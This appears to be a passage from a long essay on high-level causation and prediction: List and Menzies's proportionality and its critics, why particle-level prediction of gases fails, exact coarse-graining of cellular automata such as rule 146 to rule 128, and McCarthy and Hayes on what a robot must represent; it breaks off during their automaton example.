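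We evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the possible situations most similar to the actual one in which its "if" clause is true. David Lewis, whose theory of counterfactuals is the standard one, held that no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself. This makes the first condition automatically true for any F and G that both happened. List and Menzies therefore let other situations count as equally similar, so that "more than 50 milligrams" can fail the condition. This change causes problems discussed later.

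### An intention with three realizers

Their main example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, where researchers wanted to build prostheses that paralysed people could control by intending to move. Andersen's team recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Many different sequences of individual firings have the same average rate, so many firing patterns can realize the same intention.

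Suppose there are just three such patterns, N₁, N₂ and N₃. The monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, N₁ realizes the intention this time, and the monkey reaches. Whether the intention or N₁ makes the difference depends on facts about N₂ and N₃.

| Patterns that would produce the reach | What would have happened without N₁ | Does the intention make a difference? | Does N₁ make a difference? |
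|---|---|---|---|
| All three | N₂ or N₃, and the same reach | Yes | No |
| Only N₁ | N₂ or N₃, which could easily have occurred, and no reach | No | Yes |
| Only N₁ | N₂ or N₃, which could not easily have occurred, and no reach | Yes | Yes |
| All three | No intention and no reach | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, the intention passes both conditions because the monkey reaches whenever it has the intention and doesn't when it lacks it. N₁ fails the second condition because without it another pattern would have produced the same reach. The higher-level cause therefore excludes the lower-level one, which List and Menzies call *downwards exclusion* and which reverses Kim's argument. In the next row, N₁ is the cause, and the intention fails the first condition because the monkey could easily have had it without reaching. In the last two rows, the intention and N₁ both pass, so the exclusion principle,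 restated in terms of difference-making, holds for only some systems.

List and Menzies think the top row is typical, because people expect a claim about a high-level cause to hold under any physical realization of the cause. But that expectation doesn't show that claims about intentions do hold so widely. Andersen's result doesn't show this either, because the program found only a correlation between average firing rates and reaches. To show that the pattern of individual firings is irrelevant, researchers would have to change the timing of the firings while keeping the average fixed, and see whether the monkey still reached for the same target.

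The average firing rate in the experiment is another candidate for the cause, and it is almost as coarse as the intention. If the rate and the intention always occur together, both pass the test. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer a coarse variable to a precise one, but not to prefer a *mental* variable to a coarse neural one.

Kim replied to this approach that the causation he cared about was production, in which the cause generates its effect, and that this is more than one thing depending on another. List and Menzies complain that he never explained what production is. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes contraceptive pills would count as causing himself not to get pregnant.

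Difference-making is more useful to someone who wants to control an agent, since it concerns what would happen if one changed something. But it doesn't give the intention any power that the realizer lacks. The realizer is still sufficient for the reach even in the top row, so physics is as complete as before. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey by Rubenstein, adds that a follower of Kim can restate the exclusion argument in terms of sufficiency alone, and that difference-making does not by itself answer this version. In *My brain made me do it* (2017), List and Menzies apply the reasoning about difference-making to the slogan that people aren't free because their brains cause their actions.

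### Blue disks, hemlock and Suzy's rock

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, showed that the test can give the wrong answer even for Sophie. Scientists draw a disk at random from a box containing one crimson disk and one blue disk. They get the crimson one, and she pecks. If the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue and she wouldn't have pecked, so "crimson" passes the test along with "red". Yet the exact shade still seems superfluous, because Sophie hasn't changed. This is the bottom row of the table. Scientists who will only ever use this box lose nothing by thinking that she pecks at crimson, but to choose disks for a new box they would need to know that she pecks at red.

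Jäger's other objection concerns which situations tie for most similar. A man intends to wave for a taxi, and does. If he waves for a taxi in all the tied situations, then his intention to wave for a taxi and his intention simply to wave both make a difference. If he waves to a friend instead in some of them, only the more specific intention does. If some also have him getting distracted and never waving for the taxi, neither intention does. List and Menzies let context determine which situations tie, and Jäger replies that this gives the theory an adjustable setting that nothing explains.

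Jäger also doubts that ordinary speakers allow ties at all. Anna bets Beth that if she flicked the switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the cable was brittle and the light could easily have failed. Jäger seems right about what people mean by "if". But someone who has to rely on the switch tomorrow should care about the cable, so there is good reason to consider nearby situations when the aim is control, even if nobody has said exactly how near they must be.

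On Jäger's own theory, an event and its realizer never both cause the same effect. A cause must be *required*, meaning that no more general event would have produced the effect in its absence (he excludes artificial events made by joining unrelated ones with "or"). It must also be *enough*, meaning that no more detailed event was itself required. The exclusion principle therefore survives, though the event excluded as a cause is often the realizer. Descriptions of causes become rather long on this theory. For example, Sophie pecked because the target was red, within reach and well lit, and because she was able to move.

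In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell (2017) objects to making proportionality a condition of causation. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but another poison would also have killed him, so only "drinking poison" seems proportional to his death. If causes must be proportional, then hemlock did not kill Socrates, and many other ordinary causal claims are false too.

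Suppose also that Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and that Billy, who never misses, would have thrown it if she hadn't. The window would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the second condition, while "a child's throw" passes it. List and Menzies explicitly set aside cases with backup causes, but McDonnell objects that any plausible theory of causation should handle one this simple. The distinction also matters in practice, because whoever decides which child to punish needs to know that Suzy threw the rock.

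McDonnell concludes that proportionality makes an explanation better but is not required for a causal claim to be true. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, also denies that causes have to be proportional, and defends a different reply to Kim from List and Menzies's. On this weaker view, the intention and its realizer can both be causes, and the question is which to cite.

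### Scarlet rather than cyan

According to Woodward's *interventionism*, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. Woodward proposed that a good explanation uses a proportional variable, one whose different values correspond to different values of the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argued that this standard can't justify preferring high-level explanations, as Woodward wanted it to.

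A variable needs at least two values. People who prefer "red" to "scarlet" usually assume that the alternative to scarlet is "not scarlet", but that variable isn't proportional, because Sophie also pecks at crimson. Franklin-Hall made cyan the alternative instead. If the trainers change the target from scarlet to cyan, Sophie stops pecking, and each value goes with exactly one outcome. So "scarlet rather than cyan" is as proportional as "red rather than not red". The same method works for any event that an intervention could have prevented. One value is the exact micro-state that led to the event, and the other is any exact micro-state that would have prevented it, so proportionality provides no reason to go to a higher level.

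Franklin-Hall thinks it goes too far to make the obvious reply, that a variable's values should be exclusive, so that nothing has two of them at once, and exhaustive, so that every possibility has one. "Scarlet or cyan" isn't exhaustive, because it has no value for a green target. But Sophie might also peck if somebody gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. To cover every possibility, we would have to say that she pecked because of a red target or food or tickling or stimulation, as opposed to none of these. Similarly, ecologists explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. The exhaustive explanation would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, which is true but gives almost no information about what happened.

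Preferring *stable* relationships, which hold under many background conditions, does not rule out such variables. Red targets need good light and a working optic nerve, whereas the long list needs the right conditions for every item on it. But Franklin-Hall writes these conditions into the variable: a red target in good light seen by a healthy eye, or food with enough moving air to carry the smell, and so on. The resulting variable is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as a law of physics, but no scientist would use it.

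According to Rubenstein, Woodward answers by looking at how scientists choose variables. They use separate variables for things that they can manipulate independently and that work through distinct pathways. One can tickle a pigeon while showing it any colour, so tickling and colour should be separate variables, and each only has to be exhaustive over its own range. This deals with the long list. It also deals with "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out most colours. Adding variables for green and crimson wouldn't fill the gap, because a target can't be scarlet and green all over, so those variables wouldn't be independent. The rule also gives a reason to cite the hemlock in Socrates' case, because hemlock and arsenic kill in different ways and a murderer can give either or both.

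The demand for exhaustive and exclusive values works fairly well once the variables have been settled in some other way. The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as one pathway. If humans and bees remember things using different brain structures, a strict standard would say that their memories work through distinct pathways, and would split "remembering" into a separate variable for each kind of brain. The philosopher Brian Weatherson suggests using the standards of the special science concerned, here psychology. This gives psychologists the answer they want, but only because their own standards decide the question. Franklin-Hall dismisses the general strategy of deferring to scientists' choices as "a puffed-up science report".

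She considers two other ways to restrict the variables. One is to require that they stand for natural properties, those that "carve nature at its joints". Rubenstein describes a difficulty with this. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red things and at yellow things, and physicists discover that red and yellow objects all reflect a special kind of photon that the pigeon's eye can't tell from any other. "Red or yellow" would then be a natural property at the micro-level, but it would explain the pecking no better than before.

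The other way is to prefer variables that people can manipulate, as the philosopher John Campbell has proposed. We can change what somebody does much more easily by talking to them than by rearranging their neurons, which is a reason to explain their behaviour by their beliefs. This restriction seems the most promising if the aim is control, since a pigeon's trainer can set colours and a neuroscientist with an electrode can set the activity of the cerebellum. However, it makes the right level depend on who is using the explanation, and Franklin-Hall wanted to explain why high-level accounts are better for everyone.

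Proportionality also applies only to coarser and finer versions of the same variable, so it does not support treating a car as a black box that speeds up when the driver presses the pedal. Franklin-Hall notes that with an account of the engine's parts, we can answer every question we could answer with the black-box account, and can also say what would happen if a part broke.

### When further detail makes no difference

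The best-supported claim for the higher level may be a more modest one, which Woodward calls *conditional irrelevance*. Suppose that intervening on a macro-variable changes the effect. The micro-variables are conditionally irrelevant if, once we fix the macro-variable's value, changing them in any way compatible with that value doesn't change the effect. To test this on the monkey, we would first change its intention and see whether the reach changes. We would then hold the intention fixed, replace N₁ with N₂ and then with N₃, and see whether the reach stays the same.

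Smoking fails this test in Sober's example, because the risk of cancer among smokers still depends on which carcinogen they inhale. The colours in the Sophie example pass, or nearly pass. Rubenstein mentions the philosopher Bram Vaassen's point that physics allows a red target to eject a stray particle with enough momentum to kill the pigeon. Conditional irrelevance therefore has to mean, in practice, that almost all the micro-variation makes no difference, and anyone who uses the coarse variable accepts a small risk of error.

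The test requires real interventions, not just a comparison of similar situations. A coin's size and shape affect the sound it makes when it hits the floor, but a government could change its value by decree without touching the metal, and the sound would stay the same. The value can still seem to make a difference, because a coin worth a different amount would probably have been a different size and so would have sounded different. Verónica Gómez Sánchez uses cases like this against accounts that rely on counterfactuals. One might worry that what a belief is *about* is like the coin's value, and merely accompanies a brain state that is the real cause. The belief's case is harder to settle than the coin's, because it is much harder to think of a way to change what a belief is about and nothing else.

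The realizer, N₁, is still a cause of the reach even though it is conditionally irrelevant, and someone who cites it makes no mistake. According to Rubenstein, Woodward used to count it against a variable if several of its values had the same effect, but now holds that using the coarse variable is optional. He adds that the micro-explanation is never available in practice, because nobody knows the exact physical state of a brain or even the exact laws.

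Alexander Gebharter and Markus Eronen argued in 2023 that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes are autonomous, and that *specificity* is more informative. Roughly, a cause is specific if it gives fine control over its effect, as a volume knob gives finer control over a radio than its on-off switch. If Sophie the pigeon can only peck or not peck, someone who can choose any shade has no more control over her than someone who can choose only between red and not red. If she pecked harder at brighter reds, choosing the shade would give more control. When both variables cover the same situations and someone can set either exactly, the coarse one can apparently give as much control as the fine one but not more, although some numerical measures of causal strength weight the micro-states in ways that change this result.

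If the two levels tie, the coarse variable is still useful because it is much easier to measure and set. Even Dennett's Martians, who have no such difficulty with either level, would learn something by discovering that N₁, N₂ and N₃ all lead to the same reach. Andersen's prosthesis depends on a fact of this kind. A device that moved only when it detected the exact pattern N₁ would hardly ever move, because a patient who forms the same intention twice will almost never produce the same sequence of firings.

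## Why prediction from particles fails and when coarser laws succeed

Only Laplace's intellect and Dennett's Martians can follow every particle. If the thirsty woman were also cold and tried to predict from the room's molecules what turning on a heater would do, she would face four independent obstacles.

To predict how a gas will behave from its particles, someone would have to measure its starting state. A litre of air contains roughly 10²² molecules, each with a position and velocity that take six numbers to specify. No instrument can measure them all at once. Everything else in the universe also exerts a pull on the air, and Schwartz (2021), in *Lecture 3* of a Harvard course on statistical mechanics, concludes that we can never hope to know the state of a gas exactly.

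She could instead consider every state compatible with her measurements, but there are far too many. Even if each molecule could only be slow or fast, as in the toy room, a litre of air would have 2 to the power 10²² micro-states, a number with about 3 × 10²¹ digits. She could compute a random sample of them, which often works well, but then she is starting from a coarse description, such as the temperature, and using the particles only to work out what follows.

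A nearly perfect measurement wouldn't be good enough either, because small errors grow at every collision.

Finally, the computation would take very long even if she knew the exact state. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (Givental, 2026) estimates that a molecule of air collides about five billion times a second, which makes some 2.5 × 10³¹ collisions a second in a litre. A computer that could work out 10¹⁸ collisions a second would take about 800,000 years to simulate one second. A faster computer would shorten that time, but it would not correct errors in the starting state.

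### How fast an error grows

Schwartz treats the molecules as hard balls of radius R that travel an average distance ℓ, called the mean free path, between collisions. Suppose one molecule's path is off by a tiny sideways distance ε. It hits the next ball at a slightly different point, so it bounces off at an angle that is wrong by about ε/R. By the time it has travelled the distance ℓ to its next collision, the wrong angle has put it off course by about ℓ × ε/R. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about ℓ/R, and after n collisions it is

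εₙ ≈ ε₀ × (ℓ/R)ⁿ

In air, ℓ is about 10⁻⁷ metres and R is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, so the error grows about a thousandfold at each collision. An error of 10⁻³⁰ metres therefore takes about seven collisions to grow by a factor of 10²⁰ and reach the size of a molecule. After that, the molecule may miss another that it would otherwise have hit, and its path will be completely different.

Other physicists use somewhat different factors. Givental puts the typical growth factor at about 300, but also calculates with a cautious value of 10, because some collisions shrink the error. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) uses a formula that gives about 4,000 for nitrogen.

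| Estimate | Growth per collision | Collisions for 10⁻³⁰ m to reach 10⁻¹⁰ m |
|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and Phillips | 4,000 | about 6 |
| Schwartz | 1,000 | about 7 |
| Givental, typical | 300 | about 8 |
| Givental, cautious | 10 | 20 |

So it takes roughly ten collisions, or two billionths of a second. Better instruments hardly help, because on Schwartz's figures, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only one collision. An error in his lecture illustrates this. He asks what happens to a molecule of air if somebody waves an arm ten kilometres away, which changes the gravitational force on the molecule by about 10⁻⁵⁰ newtons. He says that this moves the molecule by 10⁻³² metres between collisions, and that its direction is completely different after eight collisions. But his figures for the acceleration (10⁻²³ metres per second squared) and the time (10⁻⁹ seconds)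 give a shift of only 10⁻⁴¹ metres. Correcting this billionfold error raises the answer from eight collisions to eleven. A course note from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory gives a more extreme case, in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe changes the paths completely after about 60 collisions.

The estimate assumes that molecules are hard balls that lose no energy when they collide, that the collisions are neither unusually direct nor unusually glancing, and that every flight has the average length. It includes the error of only one molecule and assumes the others have none. It stops working once the error is as large as a molecule. More careful work in *Kinetic Theory Estimates for the Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy and the Largest Lyapunov Exponents* supports its general form. In a thin gas of hard balls, the paper reports, errors grow at a rate proportional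 to the collision frequency times the logarithm of the inverse density. The rough estimate gives the same relationship because ℓ/R is proportional to the inverse density.

The least realistic assumption is that molecules have exact paths. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that quantum mechanics makes a nitrogen molecule's sideways position uncertain by at least 3 × 10⁻⁹ metres, about 18 times its radius, by the time it next collides. An error as small as 10⁻³⁰ metres is therefore possible only in a classical idealisation, and in real air even the next collision is unpredictable.

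Givental concludes that exact molecular paths have no physical meaning and that the universe's future isn't predetermined. If so, even Laplace's intellect would have no exact positions to know. But Givental also accepts that the equation for the quantum state is deterministic, so the conclusion depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics, though the woman with the heater can't do the calculation on any interpretation.

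### Why the gas law survives

She can still be confident that the heater will warm the room. Collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total, so an error about which molecules have the energy can grow very quickly and not affect the temperature. In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) similarly contrast the molecules in an office, whose paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, with the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature and works very well.

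Chaos even makes the coarse description simpler. The probability of each possible state of N molecules at each time is a function of 6N + 1 variables. Schwartz explains that collisions scramble the relationships between molecules so thoroughly that physicists can treat their velocities as independent and describe all the molecules with a function of only seven variables. This assumption of independence, called molecular chaos, is never exactly true, because two molecules that have just collided move in related directions, but it is an excellent approximation for most systems.

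A variable can be coarse and still be unpredictable. The PPPL note says that butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July, but that they can make it rain on July 28 instead of July 30. "Rain on July 28" covers an enormous number of micro-states, yet nobody can predict it in May. A forum post, *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, describes a one-metre box of argon and asks whether moving one atom by 10⁻¹⁰ metres would change which half of the box has more atoms 20 seconds later. The box holds about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so the halves will normally be equal to within about one part in 10¹². Nobody can tell from the temperature and pressure which half has the tiny majority, even though there are only two possible answers.

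Human actions can also amplify microscopic differences. Albrecht and Phillips consider a coin toss in which the timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond. They trace this variation to molecules jostling in the fluid around the nerve cells, and so to quantum uncertainty. At a hand speed of five metres per second, the variation changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to turn heads into tails. They offer this only as a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably left out significant factors. If they are right, the best possible forecast from the particles before the toss is 50–50, the same forecast people already make without particle data.

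### Rule 110 and the lack of shortcuts

The amount of computation needed to simulate a system matters less if there is a shortcut, as there is for a glider in the Game of Life. Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems have no shortcut. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if no method of finding its exact outcome is much shorter than running it. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires computing all million steps or doing an equivalent amount of work.

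His main examples were *elementary cellular automata*. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is named after the number its eight outputs form when read in binary.

| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
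|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under rule 110, small structures move across a regular background and interact when they meet. With the right starting row, these interactions can carry out any computation that a computer can. Some questions about rule 110 are therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no single method answers them correctly for every starting row. Such a method could determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved is impossible.

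These results are easy to overstate. Undecidability concerns what will *ever* happen, but anyone can find the state after a million steps by running the rule a million times. It is also a worst-case result, and some cases are easy to predict. For example, a row of zeros stays all zeros under rule 110. Even when a process has no shortcut, a faster computer can simulate it and finish first. Wolfram's claim that irreducible systems are common in nature is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments.

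*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes a similar result by the physicist Seth Lloyd about predicting decisions. Any general method for predicting what a decision-maker will choose within a time limit must sometimes take longer than that limit, even when the decision-maker is predicting its own choice. But the result is about methods that work for *every* possible decision-maker, so the flatmate can still predict that a thirsty woman will go to the tap.

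### When a coarse law is exact

The pessimistic argument also assumes that we want the exact outcome. Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that coarse information is usually enough, and they tested whether complicated automata have simpler coarse-grained versions. They gave a fuller report in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

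Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and uses a many-to-one map, or *projection*, P, to replace each block with a single coarse cell. They then look for a coarse rule such that one step of it matches N steps of the original. If A stands for N steps of the original rule and B for one step of the coarse rule, the condition is

P(A(row)) = B(P(row)) for every starting row.

Running the cells and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining and then running the coarse rule. So if two rows look the same after coarse-graining, their futures must also look the same. The toy room fails this test if its laws warm one cold state and leave another cold, because no exact law can then predict the next macro-state from "cold" alone.

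It is hard to know in advance which projection will work, so Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for one. They tried all 14 non-trivial ways to sort blocks of two cells into 0s and 1s, all 254 for blocks of three and all 65,534 for blocks of four. They also used a method that starts by merging two kinds of block, then merges whatever else the condition requires. This method fails if every kind of block ends up in the same group.

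They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, all except rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or 0 and 1 swapped. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched blocks of up to seven cells by abandoning a projection as soon as part of it broke the condition. They found 56 new coarse-grainings of one elementary rule into another, but none for the 16 remaining rules. It is still unknown whether those rules can be coarse-grained with larger blocks.

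The success rate is high partly because the automata apply one simple rule everywhere. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a coarse-graining onto 0s and 1s. Israeli and Goldenfeld compared them with random automata whose cells have four possible values, as a block of two does. Only about one in 16 million of the random automata could be coarse-grained in this way. If physics is also local and uniform, as it seems to be, we should expect coarse laws to be much more common than they would be in an arbitrary world. Whether a system has such laws doesn't depend on the limits of anyone observing it.

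### From rule 146 to rule 128

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and mapped each block to 1 if it was 111 and to 0 otherwise. The coarse cells then follow rule 128 exactly, with one coarse step for every three steps of the original.

We can check this by hand by working out how three neighbouring 1s can arise under rule 146. A cell becomes 1 only if its pattern was 111, 100 or 001. Suppose the leftmost of the three cells had the pattern 001. The next cell's pattern overlaps it and must begin with 01, but 010 and 011 both give 0. If the leftmost pattern was 100, the next one begins with 00 and must be 001, so the last one begins with 01 and again gives 0. All three patterns must therefore have been 111, which means there were five 1s in a row. By the same reasoning, those five came from seven, and the seven came from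 nine.

A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are 111 now, which is rule 128. The coarse version has a third as many cells and needs a third as many steps, so it takes about a ninth of the work. Some outcomes can also be predicted without running either rule. A string of 100 consecutive coarse 1s loses one from each end at every step, so it will vanish after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of rule 146.

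The projection discards details that strongly affect individual cells. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells without changing the coarse row, the effects spread through rule 146 without limit, but the coarse future stayed the same. They contrast this with another coarse-graining of rule 146, which uses blocks of six cells and merges only four of the 64 kinds of block into two. The differences it ignores die out within a few steps. A detail can be irrelevant to a coarse variable either because its effects soon die out or because they never change which group the state belongs to. Molecular positions in a warm room are irrelevant for the second reason.

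Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so this example doesn't show that an irreducible process can have a simple and informative coarse law. Israeli and Goldenfeld construct a process that does show this, in which each cell has both a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits easily. The process is artificial because the letters and digits never interact, but it is still a valid example.

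### A predictable law that is no use

Rule 110 also has a predictable coarse-graining. The pattern 01010 can occur in its starting row but can never arise later. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in fives, mapped 01010 to 1, and mapped the other 31 possible blocks to 0. The coarse cells follow rule 0, so they all become 0 after one coarse step and stay 0.

The prediction is exact, requires no computation and holds for every starting row. But if somebody used rule 110 to run a chess program, the prediction would be the same whether the program was winning or losing. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse-graining trivial. Sornette and Osorio cite this work as showing that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from the right perspective, which is true but makes the result sound more useful than it is. One of the more informative coarse-grainings of rule 110 uses blocks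 of six cells, but it simplifies almost nothing because it keeps 63 of the 64 possible values.

Many of the other successes are also trivial. Of Song and Grochow's 56 new passages, 32 lead to rules under which every cell immediately takes the same value, and 12 lead to rule 204, under which no cell ever changes. The 240 successes out of 256 therefore show that exact coarse laws are common, but they don't show how many of those laws are useful.

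*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls Wolfram's message misleading and says irreducibility arises because we have failed to find the relevant variables. It is right that a change of scale can reveal regularities, as it does for gases. But no choice of variables gives a general shortcut for predicting the exact future of rule 110. A coarse description answers a different question, so it is useful only if someone wants that answer.

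The searches also considered only fixed blocks, which may not suit moving structures. *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that "particles and their interactions" provide a vocabulary for explaining what one-dimensional automata compute. This resembles Dennett's use of gliders, and someone following a chess program in rule 110 would probably find this vocabulary more useful than any map of blocks.

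Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a coarse description is both objective and subjective. The system determines which projections satisfy the condition, and people choose among those according to their interests.

### Can irreducibility explain agency?

Wolfram suggested that human decisions seem free because they come from irreducible computations. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that seeming free isn't the same as being free. Krumm and Müller tried to get closer to actual freedom with the idea of *computational sourcehood*. A process has this property if the only way to reproduce its outputs, typically, is to represent all the parts of the process that matter, no matter how long the reproduction takes.

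Krumm and Müller give the example of John Smith, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scanned his flat the night before, and a computer locked in a safe has been simulating him. If the computer finishes before breakfast, the scientists can show him the prediction in advance. If it finishes later, they can open the safe and show him that it got the answer without looking at what he did. Krumm and Müller argue that how long the simulation takes can't affect whether he chose freely, but they think it matters whether the computer had to represent something like his memory of his wife to predict the omelette.

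Krumm and Müller conjecture that computers able to run any program must usually go through a program's steps to get its output. Textbook designs work this way, but Krumm and Müller couldn't prove that every possible design must, or settle on the right formal statement of the conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, even a Martian would need some counterpart of John's thoughts to predict him exactly. That would support Dennett's view that there is something objective for the Martian to miss. However, the steps that matter might be patterns of neural activity that don't correspond neatly to "remembering his wife". The conjecture is also about exact outputs, whereas a friend who knows it is John's wedding anniversary might guess the omelette without simulating anything.

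Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that a truly autonomous system must have an undecidable future. The argument requires the system to be able to pursue arbitrary goals, which takes a universal computer. Azadi's own lemma, however, implies that the behaviour of finite machines is decidable. Undecidability seems unnecessary for agency, since a chess program that looks six moves ahead and then stops has a decidable future but chooses moves for their expected consequences. It also seems insufficient, since the cellular automaton Rule 110 has an undecidable future and doesn't choose anything.

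Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, objects to this whole approach because if an earlier mechanism fixes an act, it does so no matter how much computation is needed to work out the result. This is a good objection to deriving free will from irreducibility. It matters less for choosing a useful description, because a prediction doesn't help someone who has to act before it arrives.

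### Coarse descriptions without beliefs

The obstacles to calculating with particles are a good reason to use some coarser description, but they don't favour beliefs and desires over other coarse variables. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which each cell contains a 1 for a car or a 0 for an empty space. A car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays put. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and found an exact coarse law with three states, for pairs with no cars, one car or two. These correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Real drivers have beliefs and desires, but someone predicting a jam may only need to count cars.

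Thirst, blood sugar and the average firing rate of a group of neurons are also coarse descriptions, of a single person, and each avoids the impossible calculation with particles. Showing that beliefs and desires are the right choice for some purpose therefore takes evidence about how well they predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition suggests testing whether nearly all the brain states that count as wanting a drink and believing that the tap works lead to a filled glass in the same kitchen. If half of them lead to the fridge instead, "wants a drink" is still useful for predicting whether the person will leave their chair, but someone who needs to know whether the person will run the tap should find a finer description.

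## What a designer must let an agent represent

Suppose an engineer wants to build a robot to fetch the thirsty woman her glass of water. The robot has to work out which of its movements would get the water to her, so it needs a language to describe the kitchen and its own options. The engineer has to choose that language before writing the program, so the choice between high-level and microphysical descriptions becomes a practical one.

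John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, worked for almost half a century on what a designer must let an agent represent. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996), he argued that a language of molecular positions and velocities is inadequate for a robot that can't observe them, even though it may be the best one for deriving the laws of thermodynamics.

### Three kinds of adequacy

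The argument comes from an earlier paper, McCarthy and Hayes's *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), which observed that the best way to represent a gas depends on whether one wants to state general laws or particular facts. Physicists derive the thermal and optical properties of gases by treating a gas as a huge number of particles, but what people know about a particular sample is its pressure, temperature and flow.

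McCarthy and Hayes therefore distinguished three ways in which a representation can be adequate.

- It is *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. A collection of interacting particles qualifies, and so does a single giant quantum wave function.
- It is *epistemologically adequate* for a person or machine that can use it in practice to express the facts it actually has. Particles and wave functions both fail this test for facts like "John is at home" and "dogs chase cats".
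- It is *heuristically adequate* if it can express the reasoning that someone actually goes through in solving a problem. They proposed this idea tentatively and made little use of it.

The definition covers only what a robot can express in practice, and in practice the particle language can't express "John is at home". In principle, the robot could believe that the actual particle arrangement belongs to the set of arrangements in which the sentence is true. Physicists do something similar when they translate "20 degrees" into a probability for each possible state of the molecules, but they have a short formula that gives the probabilities. Nobody has such a formula for John's being at home.

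Epistemological adequacy depends on the user. Ordinary language is adequate for the facts people tell each other, but not for what they know about recognising a particular face. A being that could sense every molecule might find the particle language adequate, so this argument supports only the claim that high-level descriptions suit limited observers. An engineer needs no more than that, because every robot anyone can build is limited. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, dismissed beings who know every particle as a "Laplacean fantasy". He found beings with better senses more plausible, such as ultrasound that shows the inner surfaces of objects, and he expected chaos to limit even their predictions.

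People also often know more about a whole than about its parts. McCarthy's example was a baseball. Anyone who holds one can see its seams and feel how much it gives when squeezed. Someone who has seen a baseball taken apart also knows something about its insides, but that knowledge is less useful to them than what they know about the ball as a whole.

The robot can still have beliefs about atoms. McCarthy wanted it to accept both science and common sense, and therefore to believe in both atoms and chairs. It can know that water consists of molecules without knowing where any of them are.

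### What an automaton can do but won't

The robot also needs to represent what it *can* do. This seems awkward if the robot is a deterministic machine, because it will do only one thing. McCarthy and Hayes solved the problem with a simple model in which the world consists of interacting *automata*. Each automaton's next state depends on its present state and on the signals it receives from the others.

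To find out what an automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines and send our own signals along them. In a given situation, the automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would eventually make the condition true. The signals the automaton would have sent don't matter, because we have replaced them.

Their example has three automata, all of which start in state 0.

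- Automaton 1 sends the signal 2 while its state is 0, and the signal 1 afterwards. Its state goes up by 1 at every step.
- Automaton 3 sends 0 while its state is 0, and 1 otherwise. If it starts in state 0, it stays there.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.

Whether anything can put automaton 2 in state 1 depends on the first step, because no signal is negative and so the automaton's state never goes down.

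| Intervention at time 0 | Signal from 1 | Signal from 3 | State of automaton 2 at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Make automaton 1's signal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Make automaton 3's signal 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

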